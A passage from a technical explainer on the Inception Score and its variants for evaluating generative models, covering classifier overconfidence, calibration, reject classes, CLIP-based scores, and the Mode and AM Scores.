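| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, a small and old design | 98.9% | not given | 8.8 and 9.8 |
| Anschuetz and Zanoci | four-layer network | 99% | 9.75 (test) | close to 9.75 |
| Rudolph and colleagues | convolutional network | about 99.3% | 9.81 (training) | 9.20 to 9.36 on average |
| Schwabedal and colleagues | their own network | 99.6% | 9.73 (training), 9.61 (test) | up to 8.51, or about 7.2 with privacy |

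*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* uses yet another design, a ResNet. (Schwabedal and colleagues also used the test images to tune their classifier, so its accuracy on new digits may be slightly below 99.6%.)

These classifiers are all very accurate, but they give real digits different scores, and the scores don't follow accuracy. The classifier with 99.6% accuracy gave a lower score than the one with 99.3% on the training digits, and a lower score than the one with 99% on the test digits. The gap on the test digits is 0.14, almost as large as the 0.16 gap between Rudolph and colleagues' best quantum model and their ordinary GAN.

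The score depends on how far the most probable class is ahead of the others, whereas accuracy depends only on which class that is. Doubling the raw numbers that go into a classifier's softmax makes every prediction sharper but leaves the most probable class, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. In the earlier ten-class example, the doubling would raise the top probability from 0.91 to 0.999 and the score from 6.06 to 9.89.

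A classifier that trains longer often becomes more confident without becoming much more accurate. Two teams could therefore train the same design to the same accuracy and still give the same generated digits different Inception Scores.

It helps if a paper also reports the score of real digits, preferably from the test set. Readers can then see that 9.36 is some way below the 9.81 of real digits. Chen and colleagues' 9.8 is hard to judge without such a figure, because real images might score higher or lower with LeNet-5.

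However, dividing by the real digits' score doesn't make results from different papers comparable. Suppose real digits have a top probability of 0.999 before the doubling, with the rest spread evenly. Their score then rises only from 9.90 to 10.00, while the score of the unclear generated images rises from 6.06 to 9.89. Real digits are so easy to classify that their score depends little on how confident the classifier is about unclear ones. Schwabedal and colleagues' best GAN scored 8.51 and Rudolph and colleagues' ordinary one 9.20, but this may be partly because one classifier is less confident about badly drawn digits.

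Anschuetz and Zanoci say that their model seems to perform better, under the measures considered, than that of another team, which had used a quantum annealer. For digits, their only measure was the score. Unless both teams used the same classifier, such a comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

*MD-GAN* (2018), which trains one generator against many discriminators on different computers, comes closer to a shared standard. It uses the classifier-based score from code that the TensorFlow project had published for MNIST, and helpfully calls it the "MNIST score" to distinguish it from the Inception Score. At one point, though, it reports a better MNIST score for an experiment on CIFAR-10, which is presumably a slip.

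*MD-GAN* also computes each score from only 500 generated images. Such a small sample matters less with ten classes than with 1,000 classes, but it still matters when scores are close to the maximum of 10. If the digits come up at random, a perfect generator would score about 9.91 on average instead of 10, and single scores would typically vary by about 0.04. Anschuetz and Zanoci average over batches of 1,000 images, which would raise the perfect generator's average to about 9.96. So the two papers' scores could differ by about 0.05 even with the same perfect generator and classifier.

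Sometimes the formula differs too. *inception_score_mnist.py*, a program on GitHub, prints an "inception score" for digits, but it averages the terms for the ten classes instead of summing them, and it leaves out the exponential. Its highest possible result is therefore ln(10)/10, or about 0.23. Multiplying the result by ten and raising e to that power gives the usual score.

The reliable way to compare two digit generators is to run the same number of images from each through the same classifier. This takes little time with such small networks, but it requires the images or the generators. Researchers who want others to be able to compare results should therefore publish their classifier and either their generated images or their generator.

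## Does a confident digit classifier mean that the image looks like a digit?

No, a confident prediction means that the classifier gives one digit a much higher probability than the other nine, which can happen even if the image doesn't look like a digit. Classifiers have made confident predictions for random noise, letters and meaningless patterns. If the images come from a generator trained on digits, confidence is still some evidence of quality, but how much depends on the classifier.

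### No answer for "none of these"

An MNIST classifier is trained only on digits, so it learns to distinguish a 3 from an 8 but not from a scribble. When it receives a scribble, it still has to divide a probability of 1 among the ten digits. Giving each digit 0.1 would be the most sensible answer, but ordinary training never rewards the classifier for doing this.

Softmax also discards information that might help, because it depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. Suppose a clear 7 gets a raw number of 12 for class 7 and 2 for every other class, while a scribble gets −3 for class 7 and −13 for the others. The scribble's numbers are all much lower, but both images get a probability of 0.9996 for class 7. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) explains that softmax confidence measures which known class fits an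 image best, not whether any fits well enough.

### Noise, letters and evolved patterns

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this on a small MNIST classifier with three layers of 256 units. It misclassified only 1.69% of real test digits. They gave it five kinds of image that contained no MNIST digits and recorded the average probability it assigned to its predicted digit. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen real digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen image of that kind (chance is 50%).

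| Images | Average confidence | Real digit gets higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Printed characters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 86% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 87% | 95% |

The classifier was more confident about Gaussian noise, on average, than about the real digits it got wrong, which averaged 86%.

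Even when the classifier's average confidence on noise is 91%, the noise can get a low digit-classifier score. The score would be close to 1 if the classifier called every noise image an 8, but at least about 6 if its predictions covered the ten digits equally. Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't report which digits it predicted, so either is possible.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes images that looked like static to a person but that a digit classifier labeled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The classifier was LeNet, which had an error rate of 0.94%. An evolutionary algorithm made the images by starting with random pixels and changing some of them at random. It kept a new image whenever LeNet gave that image a higher confidence for one of the digits than it had given any earlier image. Every run found such images for all ten digits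 in fewer than 50 rounds.

A second version of the algorithm built images from regular patterns instead of separate pixels. These images had more strokes, and some had a feature of the right digit, such as vertical bars for a 1, but people still couldn't recognise them. Ten such images, one for each digit, would score 9.99, higher than the 9.81 that Rudolph and colleagues reported for real training digits.

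As with the images optimised against the Inception network, the algorithm needed the classifier's output at every step, which an ordinary generator doesn't get. But when Nguyen and colleagues showed pattern images to a second network with the same design but different random starting weights, both networks chose the same digit with at least 99% confidence for 27.3% of the images. A second classifier would therefore expose many of the pattern images, but not all.

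Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images, most of which look nothing like its training data. An image in the region for 7s can be far from the boundary with any other digit and still be far from every real 7.

Rudolph and colleagues' smallest generators drew noisy digits that a separate classifier still identified clearly. The researchers suggest that the discriminator could memorize every image such a generator made and kept pushing the generator away from them, which added the noise. The classifier was presumably right about which digits they were, so this is a milder case than calling static a 7. But high confidence still can't show whether a digit is cleanly drawn.

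### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such predictions are almost unavoidable for a common type of network, one built from ReLUs and linear steps. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input.

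If we multiply every pixel of an image by a number α and let α grow, the image eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gap between the two highest raw numbers normally grows in proportion to α. For example, if only two digits matter and the gap is 0.5α, the probability of the leading digit is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The proof covers almost every starting image, as long as no two classes have exactly the same linear part in the outer region.

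Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so α can't grow without limit and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images of uniform noise, scaling them up until an MNIST network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was only 1.5. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of the images.

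Their network was much less confident about noise they had smoothed but not multiplied, averaging 46%. This is about half of what Hendrycks and Gimpel found for Gaussian noise. The two results don't conflict, because both the networks and the noise differed, but they show that no single figure describes how confident digit classifiers are about noise.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) restates the theorem and warns that people often overstate its scope, since it covers only ReLU networks. Networks with other activation functions can have the same problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier used GELU, a smoother function, and was still confident about noise.

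### Are newer classifiers better?

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives examples of a standard network confidently misclassifying MNIST digits with added noise or rotation. The network classified a noisy 3 as an 8 with 96.9% confidence, a rotated 9 as a 5 with 98.8%, and a rotated 1 as a 2 with 100%. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers are overconfident on ordinary images. *ADS-C* (2026) describes modern classifiers as systematically overconfident and reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. That median alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because the classifiers may be right about nearly all of these images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared confidence with accuracy on ImageNet and found that three newer models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt,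 was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was typically about nine percentage points too low.

Better networks don't necessarily detect images that fit none of their labels, either. Chen, Xiao and Fang trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and tested them on 50 others. Of the unknown aircraft that got at least 90% confidence, 48.4% passed a confidence threshold for acceptance as a known type when the classifier used features from an older network, ResNet50. With features from the stronger DINOv2, 86.9% passed. Part of the increase may come from a more lenient threshold, since the DINOv2 classifier also accepted and correctly named many more of the known aircraft (49.5%, compared with 10.1% for ResNet50).

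The hardest cases are unknown images that resemble a known class. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute the classifier's unjustified confidence to overlap between the internal features it computes for these images and for the known class. This matters for generated digits because a failed 4 is more likely to look like part of a 4 or a letter than like random noise.

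### How calibration changes the score

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual way to correct a badly calibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs, called logits, by a constant T. A T above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

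In the earlier ten-class example, with digits as the classes, doubling the logits raised the score sharply. Halving them has an even larger effect:

| Logits | Top probability | Each other digit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 2 (T = 2) | 0.515 | 0.054 | 1.72 |
| Unchanged (T = 1) | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6.06 |
| Multiplied by 2 (T = 0.5) | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 9.89 |

All three rows have the same images, predicted digits and classifier accuracy. Someone who saw only the scores might think that the first generator had almost completely failed and the last was nearly perfect.

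Calibration can also change which of two generators scores higher. Suppose a second generator makes the ten digits equally often, and the classifier is certain about half of its images but splits its probability evenly between two digits for each of the others. Its score is 7.07, and scaling the logits doesn't change this, because the even splits and the certain predictions stay the same. The first generator's score rises from 6.06 with the original logits to 9.89 with doubled logits, which moves it from below the second generator to above it. So even when the same classifier scores both generators, their ranking can depend on how confident that classifier is.

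Calibrating every classifier on held-out real digits would remove some of the arbitrary differences between teams whose networks trained for different lengths of time. Temperature scaling takes little compute, because only the temperature T has to be chosen. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues found that it reduced ConvNeXt's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

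Calibrating a classifier on real digits makes its confidence match its accuracy only for real digits. A generated scribble has no correct label, so there is no accuracy for the confidence to match. Temperature scaling also can't remove the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved, because dividing the logits by a constant only means that an image has to be further from the training data to get the same confidence. It can even make calibration worse on unfamiliar images, as it did for one model, EVA, when Hekler and colleagues tested heavily corrupted photographs.

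### Can confidence still rank generated digits?

Generators trained on digits seldom produce pure noise, so a classifier's confidence may still rank their images in roughly the right order. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results support this. Their classifier gave Gaussian noise 91% confidence on average, but a real digit got higher confidence 90% of the time. They conclude that the probabilities are misleading as they stand but useful for detecting unusual images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) also reports that simple confidence measures are hard to beat for finding a classifier's mistakes, except on photographs with added noise and images altered to fool the classifier.

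This is a good reason not to dismiss the digit-classifier score. A generator whose images get 60% confidence is probably worse than one whose images get 99%. But the ranking is weakest for the images that matter most. Hein and colleagues chose a confidence threshold that 95% of real digits passed. Practically none of their smoothed noise passed it, but 37.4% of handwritten letters did. The score also depends on the sizes of the probabilities, not only their order, so even if confidence ranks single images correctly, the score may rank generators incorrectly.

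### Adding a reject class

A researcher can add an eleventh class to the classifier for images that aren't digits. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, call this a background or garbage class. Training the classifier to use it requires examples of non-digits, which can never cover everything a generator might produce.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their evolved patterns. They put 6,000 of them into an eleventh class, retrained LeNet, evolved new patterns against the retrained network, and added those to the class too. After 15 rounds, the class made up a quarter of the training set, but the algorithm could still find unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. This worked better on ImageNet, where one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that the patterns are easier to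 tell apart from photographs than from digits.

More recent results are more encouraging for non-digits that nobody has optimised. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) found that adding an extra class was a strong and simple method, especially on large sets of photographs. They also ran a test with digits as the known classes, the letters a to m as training examples of non-digits, and n to z as new non-digits. Some letters are almost impossible to tell from digits, such as l from 1 or g from 9.

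Two other methods train the network to spread its probability evenly over the digits when it sees a letter. They correctly recognised and accepted only 58.1% to 88.7% of the 1s, compared with over 96.7% for digits other than 1 and 9. Methods without this training, including the extra class, treated the digits more evenly. But no method can tell from the image alone whether a single vertical stroke is a 1 or an l.

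Including a reject class in the score as an eleventh class can make rubbish count as extra diversity. A generator that makes perfect digits in ten images out of eleven, and obvious rubbish in the eleventh, would score 11, while one that makes only perfect digits would score 10. It is better to leave the rejected images out of the score and report how many there were. The count is necessary because a generator could produce 90% rubbish and still score 10 on the remaining images.

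### Checking for images outside the domain

A researcher can also keep the ten-digit classifier, without adding a class, and check separately whether each image is a digit. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, do this for MNIST using only the ten probabilities. They average the predictions for correctly classified training images of each digit, and measure how far a new prediction is from that average. If the distance is at least as large as the smallest distance for any wrong prediction, they change the answer to "not known".

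Comparing the classifier's prediction for an image with its average prediction for real images of the same digit catches ambiguous images, such as a 6 in the training set that got 49.5% for 6 and 49.1% for 5. But it misses static that gets 99.99% for 6, because that prediction is very close to the average for real 6s.

Hein and colleagues changed the training instead, so that the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes on noise and on the most misleading images close to it. For an MNIST network, average confidence on noise fell from 46% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, while the error rate on real digits rose only from 0.51% to 0.66%. Spreading the probability evenly also lowers the Inception Score of a generator that produces noise. If a tenth of its images were noise and the rest were perfect digits, the score would be 7.94, whereas a classifier that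 confidently assigned the noise images to digits, evenly across all ten, would give 10.

The training helped less with images that look more like digits. Average confidence on pictures of clothing fell from 65% to 24%, but on handwritten letters it fell only from 82% to 75%.

Another kind of check uses the classifier's internal features. Chen, Xiao and Fang's method tests, among other things, whether an image's features are close to those of training images of the predicted class. On bird photographs, it accepted 19.8% of the unknown birds that had at least 90% confidence, compared with 44.2% for an ordinary confidence threshold. But it also rejected 41.1% of the birds from known species, compared with 23.8% for the threshold. Digits are probably easier than bird species, but a strict check could still reject unusual handwriting along with images that don't look like digits. A generator that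 drew only the most typical 7s would then pass more easily than one that imitated the full variety of handwriting.

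## What do other substitutes measure?

If the substitute network has classes, the score still reflects how clearly and evenly the generated data fall into them, such as bird species, spoken words or types of face. If the network only outputs features, the formula still gives a number, but it no longer measures confidence or class diversity.

### Birds and flowers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2016) stayed closest to the original score in *StackGAN*, which presents a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. They fine-tuned the Inception network, which means they trained it further on new images. They made one version for CUB, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and another for Oxford-102, 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They scored 30,000 images from each model they compared and asked ten people to rank the models' images for the same descriptions, with 1 as the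 best rank.

| Model | Subject | Inception Score | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-INT-CLS | birds | 2.88 | 2.81 |
| GAWWN | birds | 3.62 | 1.99 |
| StackGAN | birds | 3.70 | 1.37 |
| GAN-INT-CLS | flowers | 2.66 | 1.87 |
| StackGAN | flowers | 3.20 | 1.13 |

The models ranked in the same order by Inception Score and by human judgment, but the gaps between them differed. On birds, GAWWN beat GAN-INT-CLS by 0.74 points in score and 0.82 in average human rank. StackGAN beat GAWWN by only 0.08 points but 0.62 ranks. One reason may be that people could also judge whether a picture fitted its description. The score can't reflect this, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a clear picture of a sparrow counts just as much if the text asked for a cardinal.

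Because the classes are narrow, small details can affect the score. StackGAN's bird images scored 3.35 at 128×128 pixels and 3.70 at 256×256. The scoring program first enlarges every image to 299×299, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger images must contain more detail, not just more pixels. Their argument is reasonable, since similar species may differ only in the beak or plumage.

The StackGAN paper also tested a technique that slightly varies the encoding of each description. The technique made the birds' poses more varied and raised the score from 3.31 to 3.70. But a bird in a new pose is still the same species, so the extra poses can't have raised the score by themselves. Clearer images are a more likely cause.

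On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, StackGAN scored 8.45 with the original Inception network. This is more than twice its score for birds, yet its developers say that its COCO images are of lower quality. The bird score came from a different classifier, so comparing the two scores is meaningless.

The bird scores are also surprisingly low. According to *Fine-grained Text to Image Synthesis* (2024), researchers usually reserve 50 of the 200 species for testing. If the network recognised each of these 50 species with certainty, a set of clear pictures with equal numbers of each species would score 50.

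The fine-tuned network is part of the problem. *TISE* (2021) found that it is under-confident on birds, meaning it is right more often than its probabilities suggest. Calibrating it by temperature scaling gave T = 0.598, which multiplies the logits by about 1.67. In the earlier ten-class example, this would raise the score from 6.06 to 9.60. *TISE* recommends the calibrated score, which it calls IS*, and reports that calibration also corrected an inconsistent score for one of the models.

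### Spoken digits

The formula also works with sound. Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, trained GANs on one-second recordings of people saying the digits zero to nine. One model, WaveGAN, generates the sound wave directly. The other, SpecGAN, generates a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and a program then converts it to sound. To compute the score, they trained a classifier with one class for each digit. It classified 93% of the test recordings correctly.

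Real training recordings scored 9.18 and real test recordings 8.01. This gap is almost ten times the gap Schwabedal and colleagues found for handwritten digits, so it matters much more here whether the real recordings come from the training or test set. Donahue and colleagues say any score above 8 should count as evidence that a generator has overfitted its training data. That seems too strong, because a generator could also beat the test recordings by producing only clear, typical speech. None of their models came close to 8.

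They also asked people to listen to 300 recordings of each digit from each model and say which digit they heard. Generated recordings have no true labels, so the percentages in the table show how often the digit people heard matched the classifier's label. The last two columns are ratings from 1 to 5.

| Recordings | Inception Score | Same digit as the classifier | Sound quality | Speaker diversity |
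|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test recordings | 8.01 | 95% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| SpecGAN | 6.03 | 66% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| WaveGAN | 4.67 | 58% | 2.3 | 3.2 |

SpecGAN scored higher than WaveGAN, and people agreed with the classifier more often about which digits SpecGAN had produced. But they preferred WaveGAN for sound quality and variety of speakers, and rated both equally easy to understand, at 2.8. Sound quality affects the score only if it changes the classifier's predictions. Variety of speakers doesn't affect it, so a generator that said all ten digits in one voice could still score 10.

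SpecGAN may also have had an unfair advantage because the classifier, like SpecGAN, works with spectrograms. SpecGAN's poor sound quality may have come from converting its spectrograms to sound rather than from the GAN.

A copy of the dataset made with a speech synthesiser scored 5.02, lower than SpecGAN. Speech synthesisers usually pronounce digits clearly, so the classifier may have made less confident predictions just because the voices were unlike those it was trained on. Nobody rated these recordings, so this explanation is a guess.

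As with handwritten digits, the score is better at detecting complete failures. Two versions of WaveNet, another sound generator, scored 1.07 and 1.29, and Donahue and colleagues heard no coherent words in either version's output.

### Zeros and ones

Wang, Muszynski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modelling powered by room-temperature polariton condensates*, used a classifier with two classes, so the highest possible score was 2. They shone a laser in the shape of a printed 0 or 1 onto a thin film, where it created a condensate of polaritons, which are part light and part matter. The condensate's glow varied from shot to shot, and a GAN learned to turn pictures of the glow into handwritten digits.

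They compared this with two other inputs, the same laser pattern reflected from a mirror and a plain printed digit, both with random noise added by a computer. They trained each version four times and tested it on 2,304 images, split evenly between the two digits. The last column shows how similar the generated images were to one another, measured with SSIM (lower means more varied).

| Input to the GAN | Correct digit | Inception Score | Similarity |
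|---|---|---|---|
| Condensate | 100.00% | 1.9987 | 0.684 |
| Reflected laser | 99.89% | 1.9992 | 0.792 |
| Printed digit | 94.02% | 1.9727 | 0.697 |

All three scores are close to 2. The researchers requested both digits equally often, so the diversity term is almost at its maximum unless many more 0s turn into 1s than 1s into 0s, or the reverse. A clear 1 counts in full even when the researchers requested a 0. In one training run with printed digits, only 71.6% of the images showed the right digit, but the score was still 1.94.

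The laser version had the highest score and the least varied images. Wang and colleagues call this failure "invisible to standard GAN metrics", meaning the score and the percentage of correct digits. Yet they write in their abstract that the condensate improved the Inception Score over both alternatives. In their table, the laser version is ahead by 0.0005, which is less than the variation between training runs.

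### Sixteen types of face

The 16 face classes in *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* combine four yes-or-no attributes: male, black hair, smiling and young. Diversity then means producing all 16 combinations equally often. Variation in glasses, pose or background doesn't count, and neither does the difference between blond and brown hair.

If the attributes are independent, the score is the product of four two-class scores, each between 1 and 2. With clear faces and an even mix of each attribute, the score is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If every face has an ambiguous half-smile and the classifier always gives smiling a probability of 0.5, the factor for smiling drops to 1 and the score to 8. The score is also 8 if the generator never produces a smiling face.

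Real faces may score well below 16 even with a perfect classifier. Suppose a quarter of the people have black hair, three quarters are young, and the other two attributes are evenly split. A generator that matched these proportions could score at most 12.3. A generator that made all 16 combinations equally often would score higher, although its faces would be less representative.

*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* therefore includes the score of training images in its graphs, as the highest score a model can be expected to reach when it has to generate the whole face. As with digits, the right score falls as the model is given more pixels. If those pixels show black hair, for example, only eight combinations remain.

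With CelebA's 40 attributes, there are 91,390 ways to choose four, and each gives a different definition of diversity.

### CLIP embeddings instead of classes

Some researchers replace Inception with a network that has no classes, such as CLIP. CLIP turns images and captions into embeddings, which are lists of hundreds of numbers. It was trained to give an image and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions.

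*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) used CLIP to measure the diversity of images from Stable Diffusion, because Inception learned only from ImageNet while Stable Diffusion learned from a large-scale dataset. This is a fair objection to Inception, since a single ImageNet label can hardly describe a prompt such as "a whale riding a bike".

That prompt comes from Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, who adopted the same score. They compute it as follows:

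1. Run each image through CLIP to get its embedding.
2. Apply softmax to the numbers in the embedding, as if each one belonged to a class.
3. Divide the images into splits and average the resulting "probabilities" in each split to get p(y).
4. Apply the usual formula to each split and average the scores.

The problem is step 2, because the numbers in an embedding, called coordinates, aren't mutually exclusive as a classifier's labels are. A higher probability for one label means less for the others, but a clear image can have high values for many coordinates at once. Low entropy therefore means only that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, not that the image shows something recognisable. Similarly, an even average doesn't mean that the images show many kinds of object.

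The coordinates are also arbitrary. CLIP compares embeddings by the angle between them, so rotating all of them together doesn't change CLIP's comparisons, but it can change the score. For example, suppose two images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Softmax turns these into (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), and the score is 1.12. A quarter turn clockwise changes the embeddings to (0, −1) and (1, 0). Softmax then gives (0.73, 0.27) for both, so the score is 1, the same as for two identical images.

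The score still measures a kind of diversity, because it tends to rise when embeddings differ more from image to image. If there are many coordinates, and they are independent and normally distributed with variance v, the score is about e^(v/2). A score of 1.3 then corresponds to a variance of 0.52. But the score also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every coordinate leaves the angles between embeddings unchanged but raises the score from 1.3 to about 2.9.

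Neupane and colleagues report scores from 1.255 to 1.351, each computed from 1,080 images. In one test, they compared five ways of adjusting Stable Diffusion to follow its prompts more closely. They also measured LPIPS, the average visual difference between images made from the same prompt (higher means more varied).

| Method | CLIP-based score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | 1.3147 | 0.7531 |
| iADD | 1.3035 | 0.7693 |
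| iADD + GRPO | 1.2942 | 0.7778 |
| BranchGRPO | 1.2917 | 0.7447 |
| DanceGRPO | 1.2750 | 0.7624 |

The two measures rank the methods differently. AIG comes first by the CLIP-based score and fourth by LPIPS, and the rank correlation is 0.1, although five methods are too few to estimate it well. The measures may disagree partly because the CLIP-based score pools the images from all the prompts. A cat and a dolphin have different embeddings, so a model could get a fairly high score by drawing the same cat and the same dolphin every time.

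Neupane and colleagues doubt the score for scenes with strict perspective, such as railway tracks. When they trained the model to draw these scenes with lines that meet at a vanishing point, its score rose from 1.2735 to 1.2881. They suspect that sharper and more structured images can raise the score, so they asked people to compare the images instead, and people preferred their model to the alternatives.

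CLIP could also provide real classes if a researcher compared each image with a list of captions, such as "a cat" and "a dolphin", and applied softmax to the similarities. The result would depend on the list, but each probability would refer to the class described by a caption.

### Synthetic tissue

Kahaki and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration asked whether a score can predict if synthetic tissue images are useful. Their scores with the ImageNet network averaged only 1.03. They then applied the formula to features from UNI, Virchow and Virchow2, three networks trained on pathology images, and got scores from 1.17 to 1.65.

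They see the wider range as a sign that these networks distinguish the images better. The range alone doesn't show this, because rescaling the features can also widen it.

Their comparison with a real task is more informative. They trained a network to outline cell nuclei and measured its accuracy with AJI+, which compares the outline of each nucleus with the correct one. The pathology-based score correlated with AJI+ at 0.61, and the ImageNet-based score at 0.07. With Dice, a simpler measure of overlap, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.19.

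Kahaki and colleagues don't state their sample size, but a correlation of 0.61 with a p-value of 0.012 implies only 16 data points. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.85 for the pathology-based score and from −0.44 to 0.55 for the other. The intervals overlap a lot, so the study doesn't establish that the pathology-based score is the better predictor. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since the 16 points come from only four datasets.

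They also tested 14 correlations. If none of the relationships were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 16% chance of at least one p-value this low.

The published tables list the UNI-based score for the better-trained generator's images from each dataset, and the AJI+ after adding such images to the real training data. Across the four datasets, the correlation between the two is about −0.14. Four points are weak evidence, but a strong and general relationship would probably have produced a stronger correlation.

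Some of the image sets were also tiny. For two datasets, the researchers added only 16 and 22 synthetic images to the training data, and the precision figures are consistent with sets of those sizes. Scores from so few images can easily change by chance.

The further training that removed the colour cast didn't consistently raise the new score. With UNI, the score rose from 1.44 to 1.50 on one dataset, fell from 1.62 to 1.56 and from 1.65 to 1.61 on two others, and stayed at 1.59 on the fourth. Kahaki and colleagues use the score to measure variety, not realism, so a fall isn't necessarily a mistake, and a higher score can't be taken as a sign of more realistic tissue.

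If the correlation held up on new datasets, a laboratory could use the pathology-based score to choose synthetic images before spending time on training, even though the score doesn't measure confidence or class diversity. But a low score wouldn't mean that the images were unclear or that a type of tissue was missing, because the features aren't types of tissue. The score for zeros and ones does measure confidence and class diversity, but it didn't show which model's handwriting was more varied.

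## What can be measured beside the score, or instead of it?

Most of the score's faults have a remedy, but each remedy has its own weakness, so one extra number is rarely enough. The remedies that take the least extra work reuse the classifier's predictions. Others also need real images, or the class that each generated image was supposed to show.

### When the real classes are uneven

The diversity term is highest when the generated images fall evenly into the classes, even if the real images don't. Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed a version of the score that includes the average label distribution of the training data, written t here. They called it the Mode Score:

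Mode Score = exp( average of KL( p(y|x) ‖ t ) − KL( p(y) ‖ t ) ).

Zhou and colleagues proved that this is just the Inception Score. Writing out the two divergences gives

average of KL( p(y|x) ‖ t ) = −H(y|x) − Σ p(y) ln t

KL( p(y) ‖ t ) = −H(y) − Σ p(y) ln t.

In the first line, ln t is the same for every image, so averaging over images replaces p(y|x) with p(y) in the sum that contains t. The second line has the same sum, so subtracting it from the first leaves H(y) − H(y|x), the log of the Inception Score.

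Suppose 90% of the training images are cats and 10% are dogs, and the classifier is certain about every generated image. For a generator that copies these proportions, the two divergences are 0.325 and 0, so the Mode Score is e^0.325, or 1.38. For a generator that makes cats and dogs equally often, they are 1.204 and 0.511, so the score is e^0.693, or 2, which is still higher even though this generator matches the training proportions less closely.

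A generator that has collapsed onto one very bad image gets an Inception Score of 1, the minimum. Che and colleagues also justified their new score by mistakenly claiming that such a generator could have a perfect Inception Score. The Mode Scores they computed for MNIST generators with a four-layer digit classifier are the same as ordinary digit-classifier scores.

The AM Score, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, does take the real proportions into account:

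AM Score = KL( t ‖ p(y) ) + H(y|x).

Lower is better, and the minimum is zero. In the example, the generator that copies the real proportions gets 0 and the other one gets 0.368. Zhou and colleagues compared the two scores on CIFAR-10, using the ImageNet network for the Inception Score and a CIFAR-10 classifier for the AM Score:

| Model | Inception Score | AM Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
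| Ordinary GAN | 7.04 | 0.45 |
| AC-GAN variant | 7.41 | 0.17 |
| AC-GAN variant with an extra training term | 8.56 | 0.10 |
| LabelGAN | 8.63 | 0.13 |
| AM-GAN | 8.83 | 0.08 |
| AM-GAN with classes chosen in advance | 8.35 | 0.05 |

The two scores mostly agree, but the last row has the best AM Score and only the fourth-best Inception Score. Zhou and colleagues suspect slight within-class collapse, which can make single images clearer while reducing their variety. If they are right, the AM Score rewarded the collapse. (That model also had a different discriminator, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

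CIFAR-10 is also an odd dataset for testing a remedy for uneven classes, because its ten classes are equal in size. The confidence term makes up nearly all of the AM Scores of AM-GAN and LabelGAN, so the new part of the formula did almost nothing to distinguish the better models.

Another weakness of the AM Score is that its penalty for a missing class depends on how little probability the classifier gives that class. If p(y) were zero for a class in the training data, the score would be infinite, but in practice the classifier leaves a little probability on every class. Suppose a generator never makes one of ten equally common classes. The divergence is 0.37 if the missing class gets an average probability of 0.001, but 0.83 if it gets 0.00001. A more confident classifier would thus more than double the penalty for the same fault.

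In their paper on label smoothing, Zhou and colleagues use the name "AM score" for a different formula, in which higher is better.

### Two numbers instead of one

The simplest way to tell unclear images from a lack of variety is to report the diversity and confidence terms separately, which requires no new data. For a digit-classifier score of 9.0, a diversity term of 2.197 and a confidence term of 0 would suggest a missing digit, while values of 2.303 and 0.105 would suggest unclear images. Both terms are harder to interpret with the ImageNet network.

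Ben-Yosef and Weinshall (2018), in *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets*, went further and defined new scores for quality and diversity. Both use a classifier trained on the same data as the generator. For quality, they take the classifier's internal features for a generated image and find the training image with the most similar features. If the distance between the two is d, the quality is

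a / (e^d + a),

where a is a positive constant. They average this over all the images.

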